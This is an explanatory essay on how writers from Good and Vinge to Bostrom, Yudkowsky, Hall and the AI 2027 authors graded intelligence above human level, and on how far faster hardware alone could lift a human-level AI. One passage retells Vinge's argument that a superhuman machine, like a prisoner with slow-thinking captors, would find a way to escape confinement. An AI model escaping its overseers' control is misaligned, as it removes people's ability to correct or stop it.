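# Levels of transhuman intelligence and the roles of hardware and software in reaching superintelligence

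## Human-level AI, transhuman AI and the question of what lies between

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. In the 1990s, a loose circle of computer scientists, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers began arguing about how a machine might reach it. Most of them assumed that engineers would first build an AI about as able as a person, and that something better would follow. Some expected the step from human level to superintelligence to take days, while others expected decades or even centuries. Part of the disagreement was about whether faster computers would be enough for that step or whether someone would have to find a better design.

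### What the words meant

A human-equivalent AI is one whose overall ability matches that of a capable human, whatever its mix of strengths. A computer given every human ability would still have its own strengths, above all fast and exact calculation, so its overall ability would be well above any person's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, placed such a machine "considerably on the other side of transhuman". An AI that only equals people overall would therefore need to have gaps in its human abilities that the computer's strengths make up for.

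In Lifeboat's *Kinds of Minds*, J. Storrs Hall called the idea of human equivalence misleading because chess programs had already surpassed the best humans while other machine abilities had not. Hall preferred to describe a stage in which AI capabilities cross the human range at different times. That is probably more accurate, but writers kept using "human-equivalent".

In the writing of the 1990s and 2000s, a transhuman AI is an AI above human level by any margin, though the term was used loosely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote of "superhuman" and "transhuman" machines without distinguishing them. Yudkowsky (2001) defined the terms more strictly in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where "transhuman" required a substantial lead over humans and "superintelligence" an enormous one. Hall mentions a separate use of "transhuman"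 for people who have been enhanced by technology and are on their way to becoming something else. That use can be set aside here because the argument about hardware and software concerns machines.

The lasting definition of "superintelligence" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include dealing with people and showing good sense as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks; for example, nobody can have a real-time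 conversation with the scientific community.

That definition excludes a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at dealing with people, because a superintelligence must surpass humans in "practically every" area. It must also be "much" better, so a machine only a little better than the best humans across the board would be transhuman but far short of superintelligent. There is a wide range of ability between the two, and writers in the 1990s had very different ideas about how long an AI would spend in it.

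### Hardware and software

An AI's hardware is the physical computing equipment it runs on: processors, memory and the links between them. Its software is everything else, including its algorithms, architecture, training methods and learned parameters. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because learning the parameters takes a long computation and better hardware can therefore help produce better software. Still, one can ask whether any improvement came from a faster machine or a better program, and researchers have measured both effects in chess.

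Chess players and chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side should score about ten points for every one the weaker side scores. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13, a leading program of 2021. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 1994 Pentium computer, and the server gave it roughly 200 times as much computing power per move.

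Even with the extra computing power, Rebel won none of its 1,911 games against Stockfish and drew 18. From that score, hippke estimated a rating gap of 941 ± 63 points between the programs. Stockfish was rated 3630 at those settings, so Rebel's estimated rating on the modern machine was about 2689.

| Program | Machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 1994 Pentium | 2415 |
| Rebel 6 | Modern server | about 2689 |
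| Stockfish 13 | Modern server | 3630 |

Moving the same program to a faster machine gained 274 points, and putting a better program on the same machine gained another 941. Hardware accounted for 23 per cent of the total improvement and software for the rest.

That percentage can't be assumed to hold for other cases, or even for other periods of chess. Each further increase in computing power adds fewer rating points than the one before, so hardware's share of the improvement shrinks over longer periods. By hippke's estimate, it is about half over ten years and a little over a fifth over twenty-five. The rate at which better software substitutes for computing power may be a more useful result. The two programs played about evenly when Rebel examined 16 million positions a move and Stockfish only 20,000, so a quarter-century of better programming was equivalent to an 800-fold increase in computing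 power.

Better software can also make up for older hardware. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to defeat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that the later program Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor already on sale in 1994. If so, only the software was missing three years before the match. Such comparisons are easier in chess, which has fixed rules and an agreed scale of playing strength, than in general intelligence, which has neither. But the possibility that powerful enough hardware could exist for years before the software for a particular feat also recurs in the debate about superintelligence.

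### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

That argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

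Good's forecast failed, but that alone does not undermine his reasoning. His argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human and does not explain how to reach that point. A human-equivalent AI falls short of it, since such an AI can design machines only about as well as human engineers, who have not set off an intelligence explosion.

Vinge covered the gap between human-level and transhuman AI in one sentence, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine at all, "there is little doubt that more intelligent beings can be constructed shortly thereafter". In the essay, which he first presented in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he claimed that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Besides AI, he thought this could happen through large computer networks that might "wake up" together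 with their users, interfaces so close that the user and the computer amounted to one superhuman thinker, or biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building an AI from nothing.

Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity because he thought existing models of human affairs would then stop working. Once such intelligence drove progress, he expected progress to speed up and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared this change to evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals.

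Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain. He based the range on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades and offered no comparable trend for software.

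### The discussion of 1998

The essay had enthusiastic readers, but the economist Robin Hanson thought they were not examining it closely enough. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts inviting 34 people to comment, including Good himself, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Thirteen people wrote comments, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated the essay on the Extropians email list, which was for people who hoped that technology would take humanity beyond its biological limits.

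Hanson complained that each participant in the debate preferred to discuss their own version of the singularity, so no single version got much criticism. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's claim was too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Hanson (1998) quoted this reply and then answered it in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*.

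One comment, by Max More, did pick out an assumption of that kind. More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was no sceptic about technology. He noticed that most people who resisted Vinge's conclusion doubted that human-level AI was possible. More was sure it would come at some point, but he doubted that "drastically superintelligent thinkers" would follow immediately.

More granted that a human-level AI could soon become a faster human-level AI, since that only required faster processing. But it would still have to wait for experimental results and work with slower colleagues, and it would still have a limited imagination and lose its way in long chains of reasoning. More also saw no reason why it should be good at making itself smarter. The world already had a great many human minds, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise their intelligence to a higher level.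 An AI of the same ability would have no better ideas. It might think faster than one person, but a research community could make up for that by dividing the work. More expected great improvements in intelligence to take years, decades or possibly centuries, which would be quick by historical standards but not an explosion.

This is a good objection because it applies to the one step that Vinge had treated as nearly automatic. But it relies heavily on the comparison with human cognitive scientists, who have never been able to inspect and rewrite their own brains. An AI might be able to do this with its own program, though whether that would help depends on how well it understood the program.

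Yudkowsky, who had written one of the thirteen comments, was nineteen that September and later co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called More's point "the best objection raised" because it concerned human-level AI and cognitive science and therefore had an answer. Comments were limited to 1,500 words, and he attempted a fuller reply in *Singularity Analysis*. He argued that an AI able to understand its own architecture would probably go straight past human level, though he repeatedly conceded that More could be right. The disagreement continued after the email list, and in late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held another online debate about whether AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities.

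More's objection separates two kinds of progress that Vinge's sentence had combined. Running a human-level mind faster, or running thousands of copies of it, takes more hardware but no new ideas about intelligence, while making a mind that thinks better takes new software. Vinge knew the difference, and had his own names for a mind that is merely fast and a mind that is deeper, but he did not use it when he set his dates. The strength of More's objection therefore depends on how much of the distance between a capable human and a superintelligence hardware can cover by itself. If hardware can cover most of it, the objection is much weaker, because computing power was growing on a fairly regular schedule. If hardware can cover very little, superintelligence might arrive long after fast human-level machines are common.

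The other question is whether the hardware or the software will arrive first. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and inferred that self-aware machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The Singularity Institute later similarly described AI as primarily a software problem that would need new insight and would not be solved just by Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. If they were right that software is the harder part, the first human-level program may start running in a world that already has far more computing power than the program needs.

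## The grades of machine intelligence from human level to superintelligence

Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weakly superhuman" and one that thinks more deeply "strongly superhuman." Most of the scales others proposed over the next three decades either reuse this distinction or have problems because they omit it.

### Vinge's prisoner and Vinge's dog

Vinge discusses weak superhumanity in his essay as part of an argument that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in at home with little access to the outside world, held by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, he thought, they would surely find a way to escape. The prisoner is no cleverer than the masters but has had longer to think. Because weak superhumanity requires only greater speed, hardware alone can produce it once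 a human-equivalent program exists.

At a speedup of a million to one, a week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Later in the essay he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. So he saw a limit to what such a mind could do with the extra time that faster hardware gave it.

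Vinge wrote that strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed", though he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence pictured only a faster human mind, and that anyone guessing at the world after the Singularity should think about the strong kind.

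The dog example is a good argument that speed cannot make up for every difference between minds, but a weaker one that anything could stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. People can write down what they learn and follow instructions whose purpose they do not understand, and dogs can do neither. If those are the abilities that matter, humans may have already crossed the only threshold of this kind. Hall leaned toward this view, holding that human intelligence is universal and that people could understand any particular thing a far more advanced AI did, even if they could not keep up with all of it.

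In an email discussion, the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (1998) explained Vinge's distinction in a way that comes close to a test. He wrote that a weakly superhuman AI is no better at thinking than a human with "equivalent information resources and subjective time". In principle, one could give a person the same information and as many years as the AI had experienced, then compare their answers. If the person's answers were as good, the AI was only faster. Nobody can run this test over 19,000 years, but it shows that the distinction is supposed to depend on how well the AI thinks, not how fast.

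By August 1998 the pair were called weak and strong superintelligence. Answering the question "What is superintelligence?" in *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) described the weak form as a human-like brain running at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps a person's mind copied onto a computer. At a thousand times the biological rate, it would see the world slowed down a thousandfold and could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period. Strong superintelligence would be qualitatively superior as well as faster. Bostrom used the dog example again, but he attributed the belief in such minds to "some people" and warned that the distinction between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

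The new names created a problem that Vinge's did not have, because Bostrom had already defined "superintelligence" by a high standard. An average person whose mind ran a thousand times faster would do an enormous amount of work but might never produce an important theorem. That person would be a weak superintelligence but might not meet Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

Billy Brown (1999), who wrote a good deal about the subject on the Extropians list, used "weak" and "strong" for two schools of opinion about a mind with far more powerful hardware than the brain. The weak school expected such a mind to think very fast and do many things at once without being any smarter than a person. The strong school expected the extra processing power to make it smarter, so that it would be an incredible genius at a hundred times normal brainpower and godlike at a million times.

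Vinge's strong superhumanity cannot be reached by raising the clock speed alone, whereas Brown's strong school thought that more processing power would get a mind there. The two views are less opposed than they look, because "more hardware" can mean a faster clock or a larger machine. A faster clock only speeds up the same mind, but a larger machine may also let the program consider more at once, which could change what it is able to think.

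### What counts as human level

Human equivalence, the bottom of the scale, was nearly as hard to define as the top. In his reply to More, Yudkowsky used "human-equivalent" in two senses. In the first, an AI has full human consciousness and also the "AI Advantage", his term for the combination of conscious thought with a computer's rapid processing. In the second, the AI has only part of human consciousness, but the AI Advantage raises its overall ability to human level. He guessed that this second kind of AI might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power if human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the process that wires the brain.

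Yudkowsky's example was Kasparov combined with Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and go blank for a fraction of a second while the machine part examined a million moves. With closer integration, he would still consciously look at only a dozen positions, but they would be the dozen most plausible ones five moves ahead.

The million moves come from fast hardware, but getting their results into conscious thought in a useful form depends on design. Yudkowsky also imagined a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive program code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. A copy of a human mind would not gain one however fast it ran. The AI Advantage is therefore broader than a hardware advantage, which covers only what a mind gains from running on computers without being better designed. Hardware alone could easily make an uploaded person weakly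 superhuman, but it could not turn that person into Yudkowsky's first kind of human-equivalent AI.

Brown (1999), in *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, tried to define these grades by ability, without considering what was inside the machine. On a graph of ability at every kind of problem, what people call intelligence is roughly the area under the curve, weighted toward the abilities they think important. A human-equivalent AI has a total within the human range, a transhuman one well beyond it, and a superintelligence an "astronomically large" one. Any of them may have gaps in its abilities, since, as Brown pointed out, people do not call a brilliant engineer with no social skills subhuman.

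This allows for a mind with uneven abilities, which is probably the kind people would build first. But the total area depends on the units used to measure each ability. A computer can do arithmetic billions of times faster than a person, and if that speed counts proportionally, a pocket calculator has an enormous area under its curve. The adjustment for importance has to prevent this, but Brown gave no rule for making it. Brown's superintelligence could also be incompetent in whole areas of life, which Bostrom's definition rules out. The grades don't specify whether the extra area comes from hardware or software.

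By 2001, when he wrote the glossary to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had given up on an exact point of equality and defined human-equivalence as a threshold in some domain, past which an AI could understand human concepts and do work as good as a human's. He called this definition "ambiguous and arguable". In his terms, infrahuman AI is capable of general thought but well below human level, while near-human AI is around human level and might have some abilities above it and others below. He thought near-human AIs might exist only very briefly, if at all, because a mind could pass from human level or below to strong transhumanity or superintelligence in days or hours.

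The glossary divides both higher grades, transhumanity and superintelligence, into weak and strong, but "weak" means different things in the two entries. Weak transhumanity is a difference in quality, roughly like that between Einstein and the average person, while weak superintelligence is human thought at enormously higher speeds. Strong transhumanity is a gap like that between a human and a chimpanzee, and strong superintelligence extends the comparison to dogs and possibly rocks. A very fast but otherwise ordinary AI could therefore count as weakly superintelligent without reaching the lower grade of weak transhumanity.

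### Scales that measure the machine

Yudkowsky's glossary also gives a tidier proposal, whose originator he could not remember. A transhuman would have three or four times a human's computing or cognitive capacity, and a superintelligence a hundred or a thousand times. A "Power", a term from Vinge's fiction, would have billions or trillions of times the computing power of everyone on Earth combined. Yudkowsky noted that a desktop computer built from molecular rods, a design the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed, would meet this threshold for superintelligence. He estimated that it would perform 10²¹ operations a second, ten thousand times an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ for the brain.

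If capacity means computing capacity, the grades measure hardware rather than intelligence, so hardware alone can reach all of them. A dog's brain running fast enough would then count as a superintelligence, which is the mistake Vinge's example warns against. Defining capacity as cognitive capacity avoids this mistake, but nobody knows how to tell when one mind has a hundred times as much cognitive capacity as another.

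In another instalment of the same series, Brown made a similar comparison but specified the software more carefully. Brown imagined a single human-level program running on three machines, one with the brain's processing power, one a thousand times faster and one a million times faster. The longer the program took to write, the faster the computers available to run it would be, so Brown attached dates to the speeds. The slow version might appear around 2020, the fast one a decade or two later and the very fast one in the 2050s. Brown thought even the slow version should beat the best humans at any task it could do at all, because it could concentrate nearly all its hardware on one abstract problem. The three cases differ only in hardware, at least until the program starts to rewrite itself.

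Hall's scale combines the two approaches. It adds six Greek prefixes to "human", four of which mark levels of ability. Hypohuman AI is below human level, diahuman AI is at the crossing stage described earlier, epihuman AI is just above the range of individual people, and hyperhuman AI is far above it. The other two prefixes describe character and can apply at any level. A parahuman AI is designed to work closely with people, and an allohuman AI has senses or motives unlike theirs.

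The epihuman grade is the grade in this literature most clearly defined by hardware advantage. Hall suggested imagining the ten smartest people one knows, with their egos removed and each copied a hundred times, to give a thousand very bright people willing to work on the same project. One could also imagine a single very bright person with a thousand times as long for every task. Such an AI could read a book with full comprehension in one second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall thought it could match a fairly large company or an academic field but could not take over an established industry.

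Hall expected Moore's law to bring human-level software to this grade ten years after it first appeared, on machines of the same price and with no improvement to the program. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires computing power per dollar to double every year. If it doubled every eighteen months, as Bostrom assumed in his 1998 answer, the same gain would take fifteen years.

A hyperhuman AI is a thousand epihuman AIs "all tightly integrated together", able to understand the whole of science as one subject and about as productive as the human race. Most of the step up from epihuman AI is a further thousandfold increase in hardware, but the integration seems to need new software. Humanity already has millions of scientists, and none of them understands all of science, so connecting a million minds does not by itself produce one mind with a million times the grasp. Hall did not explain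 how the integration would work.

### Later scales

Hall equated a thousand people with one person who has a thousand times as much time. Bostrom separated the two in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

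Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded organisations, but his collective form allows a group to count if it far surpasses existing groups. Given a human-level program, hardware can supply the speed form directly. It can also supply the members of the collective form, but they need a good way of working together. The quality form is the same as Vinge's strong superhumanity, and a faster clock does not produce it. In the book, Bostrom also gave "strong superintelligence" a new meaning, intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined, so the phrase can refer to either the kind of mind or the amount of intelligence.

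*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to that part of the book, suggests research projects including developing a measure of intelligence that distinguishes quality from speed, and working out which problems suit a fast mind better than a large group, and vice versa. These suggestions indicate that the definitions left much unresolved.

The LessWrong entry *relative ability* grades one skill at a time instead of the whole mind, and takes most of its examples from chess. A strictly infrahuman program can do nothing that its human operators cannot, like a chess program playing a master in 1966. An infrahuman program still loses to humans but can surprise them, as chess programs could in 1986. Par-human programs sometimes win and sometimes lose. High-human programs match exceptionally good players, as the best did just before 1996, and superhuman programs always win, which the entry dates to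 2006. By about 2016, chess programs were becoming "efficient", meaning that human advice could no longer improve their play. Optimal play, which computers reached in checkers in 2007, cannot be improved.

These grades do not always come in the same order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. A program can also play far above human level without being efficient, if it still makes occasional mistakes that masters can see. The entry advises against the term "human-equivalent" for much the same reason as Hall.

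Between "efficient" and "optimal" the entry lists "strongly superhuman", which has two meanings that correspond closely to Vinge's pair. One covers simple tasks such as arithmetic, where the machine is better by orders of magnitude because it is faster. The other covers skills so rich that humans lack some of the key ideas and cannot see how the machine wins. The entry's example is the board game Go in 2017. After playing the program AlphaGo, professionals who had thought themselves one or two handicap stones below perfect play revised their estimate to three or four.

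In late 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which used percentiles instead of analogies to define grades of machine intelligence. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, and judges them by what they can do, regardless of how they do it.

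The grades proposed by Morris and colleagues are much better than "human-equivalent" for comparing AIs with people. They are of little use above human level, because the top grade, Superhuman, covers every system that beats the best human. It would include both a fast copy of an excellent mind and a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Earlier writers had been vague about the human range and drawn most of their distinctions above it, while Morris and colleagues drew most of theirs within it.

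*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes the upper range as a series of milestones in AI research. The first is the superhuman coder. An AI company could use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish the coding tasks in AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

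Despite its name, the superhuman coder is a human-level grade with a hardware advantage, confined to one kind of work. The definition requires the quality of the best human engineer, and the coder is superhuman only in speed or number of copies. However, the thirtyfold speed applies to finished tasks, so an agent might reach it partly by making fewer false starts, which would be an improvement in software.

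The superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for all the intellectual work of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run. The scenario requires better thinking only after that grade. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human, and an artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the hardware grades first and the quality grades second, the order that Stross attributed to Vinge in 1998.

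The table aligns the scales by what a human-level program would need to reach each grade. A grade appears in both of the last two columns if its definition does not distinguish the sources.

| Scale | Around human level | Hardware alone could reach | Needs better software too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | human-equivalent | weak superhumanity | strong superhumanity |
| Bostrom, 1998 | none named | weak superintelligence | strong superintelligence |
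| Brown | human-equivalent | transhuman, superintelligence | transhuman, superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | near-human, human-equivalent | weak superintelligence | weak and strong transhumanity, strong superintelligence |
| Computing-capacity scale | none named | transhuman, superintelligence, Power | none |
| Hall | diahuman | epihuman | hyperhuman |
| Bostrom, 2014 | none named | speed and, for the most part, collective superintelligence | quality superintelligence |
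| *relative ability* | par-human, high-human | superhuman, strongly superhuman (speed) | superhuman, efficient, strongly superhuman (understanding), optimal |
| *Levels of AGI* | Competent, Expert, Virtuoso | Superhuman | Superhuman |
| *AI 2027* | none named | superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher | superintelligent AI researcher, artificial superintelligence |

### Whether "faster" is separable from "better"

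The last two columns assume that one can tell a faster mind from a better one, which is easy in theory. Brown wrote that if nobody changes the software, faster hardware makes a mind think the same thoughts sooner, and the rest of the world seems to it to slow down.

From the outside, greater speed can look like greater intelligence, because other people see only the answers and usually have a deadline. A chess program that examines more positions before its time runs out plays better moves, and its opponent cannot tell whether they came from deep search or good judgement. Yudkowsky made this point with Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in which enough brute-force computation in a simple search tree had brought qualitative improvements. In the chess experiment described earlier, Rebel 6 on the modern server would score about 83 per cent against itself on the old machine, with no added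 chess knowledge.

Stross's test still separates the two in this case. If Rebel had correspondingly longer for each move on the old machine, it should play about as well as it does on the new one, so its apparent improvement in judgement came from having, in effect, more time. Brown observed that, in general, taking ten or a thousand times as long over a problem has the same effect as using faster hardware, provided that the program does not run out of memory. The comparison therefore has to hold the amount of computation constant, regardless of the time taken. By that standard Stockfish is the better player, since it matched Rebel while examining one position for every 800 of Rebel's.

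The distinction between faster and better weakens in chess, where an 800-fold increase in speed is enough to cancel this difference in quality. In the dog's case, no increase in speed seems to be enough. Many cases probably lie between the two, where speed could make up the difference in principle but no conceivable machine would be fast enough. If a problem offers ten choices at every step, a program that tries everything can look only three steps further ahead with a thousand times the speed, and six with a million times. A program that can rule out nine of the ten choices at each step avoids this limit because it has only one path to follow.

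Brown expected each multiplication of processing power to add a roughly constant amount of ability, or more for some skills. The gains would vary with the kind of thinking. Search could use extra speed almost automatically, but the methods a mind uses to process information would need some re-engineering to benefit from it. A store of knowledge would give the same answers faster. So even the gains credited to hardware often depend on modest changes to the software.

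One participant in the discussion of Vinge's essay suspected that strong superhumanity is not a separate kind of intelligence. Intelligence might just be a search through possible solutions, which cleverer people carry out more efficiently. In that case, there could be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can yield, and minds somewhat beyond human genius would soon meet problems that grow exponentially harder. This would not help anyone hoping to reach superintelligence through hardware, because extra hardware does little to overcome exponential growth in difficulty.

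In September 1998 Bostrom gave a different reason for doubting that the line was sharp. If a superintelligence is a computation, as he thought it must be, people could in principle do everything it does by working through its program step by step, given enough time and resources. No computable mind could then be beyond humans in the way that humans are beyond dogs. This possibility matters very little in practice. At Yudkowsky's upper estimate of the brain's speed, a person doing one operation a second would need about three billion years to reproduce one second of thought, and would not understand any of it.

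Bostrom concluded that, in practice, superintelligences might have so much more processing power, and might find better concepts and methods so quickly because of it, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description of them. He also argued that education would not close the gap. A gifted child from ancient Rome, brought up today, could do whatever modern people do, because the Romans had about the same raw ability and lacked only the knowledge, but a modern person brought up among superintelligences would still fall behind.

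Copies raise the same problem as speed. Yudkowsky imagined six billion people who between them know a trillion words, and an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. Adding more people of the same kind would not help them reach that concept. He believed that extra hardware could sometimes produce such concepts, because giving more neurons to one human ability seemed to him to make perception finer as well as faster. He admitted that this would be hard to prove. If he was right, a larger machine can sometimes make a mind better, which gives some support to the strong school that Brown described.

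A mind could also match human thought in quality but not in speed. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind on hardware so weak that it would be "literally slow". In April 2000 Brown and Yudkowsky argued over a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person, which would take more than 900 years to do one working day of human thought. Brown called it useless. Yudkowsky replied that it could still rewrite its own code, however slowly, and would run much faster on the next year's hardware. He added that its makers would at least know they had solved the problem of intelligence.

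Speed and quality of mind can be distinguished in extreme cases, such as a fast dog and a slow human. They are hardest to distinguish in the middle, where a fast enough search finds what a better mind would have seen at once. People who need a cure or a proof by a certain date may have no reason to care whether speed or quality produced it. An AI is a de facto superintelligence if it achieves the results of a superintelligence in practice, whatever the source of its advantage. Hardware alone could make a human-level mind a de facto superintelligence in any field where enough speed and enough copies can replace ideas it would never have had.

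## How hardware can make a human-level mind superhuman

Suppose programmers build an AI that matches a capable human and then never improve its design. Its owners could still run it on faster chips, start more copies, give it more memory, let the copies share what they learn, and connect its thinking directly to ordinary fast software. None of this needs a new theory of intelligence, although some of it is harder to engineer than it first seems.

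*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists many such advantages, starting with those that ordinary computer programs already had over people. Programs never get bored, can follow a long procedure without losing track of a step, and take simple steps one after another much faster than neurons can.

He warned that a real AI would not necessarily inherit these strengths. It would be made of programs roughly as a person is made of cells, and people don't behave like amoebas. For example, the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, ran on chips that could do billions of exact calculations a second, and its training text was full of arithmetic. Yet it could not add reliably, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Ege Erdil's LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

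### Speed, copies, memory and sharing

Serial speed is the rate at which a mind can take steps that depend on one another. Yudkowsky noted that even the simplest human mental process can't run faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. A computer's simplest operations are far faster, so an AI might do routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person, even if creative thinking took it just as long. A fast processor can also do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but many slow neurons can't combine into a fast one.

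A trained AI can be copied without repeating its training, whereas every new human engineer needs two decades of growing up and education. Each copy needs only another machine to run on, so the number of copies would depend on how much suitable hardware existed when the program was finished.

The owners could also put the extra hardware into one larger mind. Yudkowsky suspected that people value cooperation so much partly because nobody can have a bigger brain. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. By the estimates he used, the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over the five million years that led to modern humans. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also raise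 enough money to buy hundreds of times as much hardware at once. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. The comparison also assumes that the program is designed in a way that lets it use a larger machine.

Memory is relevant to More's 1998 objection because More expected a human-level AI to lose its way in long chains of reasoning, as people do. People lose their way partly because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, whereas a computer can keep an exact record of every step. By autumn 2026 most of the leading language models could take about a million tokens into account at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Tokens are words and pieces of words, and a million of them would fill several long books. But a record is useful only if the program finds the right line in it at the right moment. Extra memory would remove some of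 the errors More expected, but not the errors of judgement.

The copies could also share what they learn. If one copy learns something by changing its parameters, its owners can load the changed parameters into all the others, whereas every surgeon has to practise a new operation even after another surgeon has mastered it. Yudkowsky expected AIs to exchange thoughts, memories and skills in the form they store them in, without first putting them into words. He thought the line between a group and an individual might turn out to be peculiar to humans.

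Replacing every copy with the best-trained one is easy, but combining what a thousand copies have learned separately is harder. Each copy has changed its parameters in a different way, and adding hardware does not provide a method for merging those changes. Copies that share everything will also tend to make the same mistakes, because they know and believe the same things.

### Joining thought to fast algorithms

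The AI Advantage, Yudkowsky's 1998 term for conscious thought combined with rapid computation, depends on design more than the other advantages do. A grandmaster who uses a chess program has to enter the position, wait, read the suggested moves and work out why they are good. The program searches quickly, but the grandmaster does the other steps at human speed and learns only the few results it displays.

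Yudkowsky's Kasparov combined with Deep Blue would skip those steps. A person checking one move a second would need nearly twelve days without sleep to get through the million moves that the machine part examines in a fraction of a second. In 2002 Yudkowsky added that this Kasparov might write new search routines and make them part of how he sees the board. An AI that could do the same could extend its own intuition by programming.

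The "codic cortex", Yudkowsky's imagined sense for code, applies the idea to perception. People can rotate an object in their heads because the visual cortex does most of the processing. Without it, they would have to reason about the object's coordinates one at a time. Yudkowsky thought human programmers lack a comparable sense for code. In 2002 he compared them to blind painters who place one pixel at a time, and he blamed this lack for the fragility of their programs. An AI with a codic cortex could watch a long program run and see mistakes directly. He thought such an AI might beat human programmers before its general intelligence reached human level.

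Optimising compilers, which translate a programmer's code into efficient instructions for the processor, already have a small part of this advantage. They have no understanding of a program's purpose, and an expert can still write better instructions by hand for a short passage. But a compiler can optimise millions of lines quickly and with consistent thoroughness, so programmers leave nearly all of this work to it.

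Other advantages on Yudkowsky's list come from software, and an AI's designers would have to build them. For example, an AI might be able to inspect its own thinking in detail, or might lack the cravings and boredom that evolution gave people.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

The most common argument for a large speed advantage compares neurons with processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz processor's clock ticks two billion times a second. If an AI thought faster than a human by the same ratio, ten million to one, it would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

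Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful version of the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They put a neuron's top rate at 100 firings a second and a transistor's at a minimum of a billion switches a second. Even if reproducing one firing took a thousand switches in a row, they calculate, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. They present this as a claim about what physics allows, not as a prediction of how any particular AI would run.

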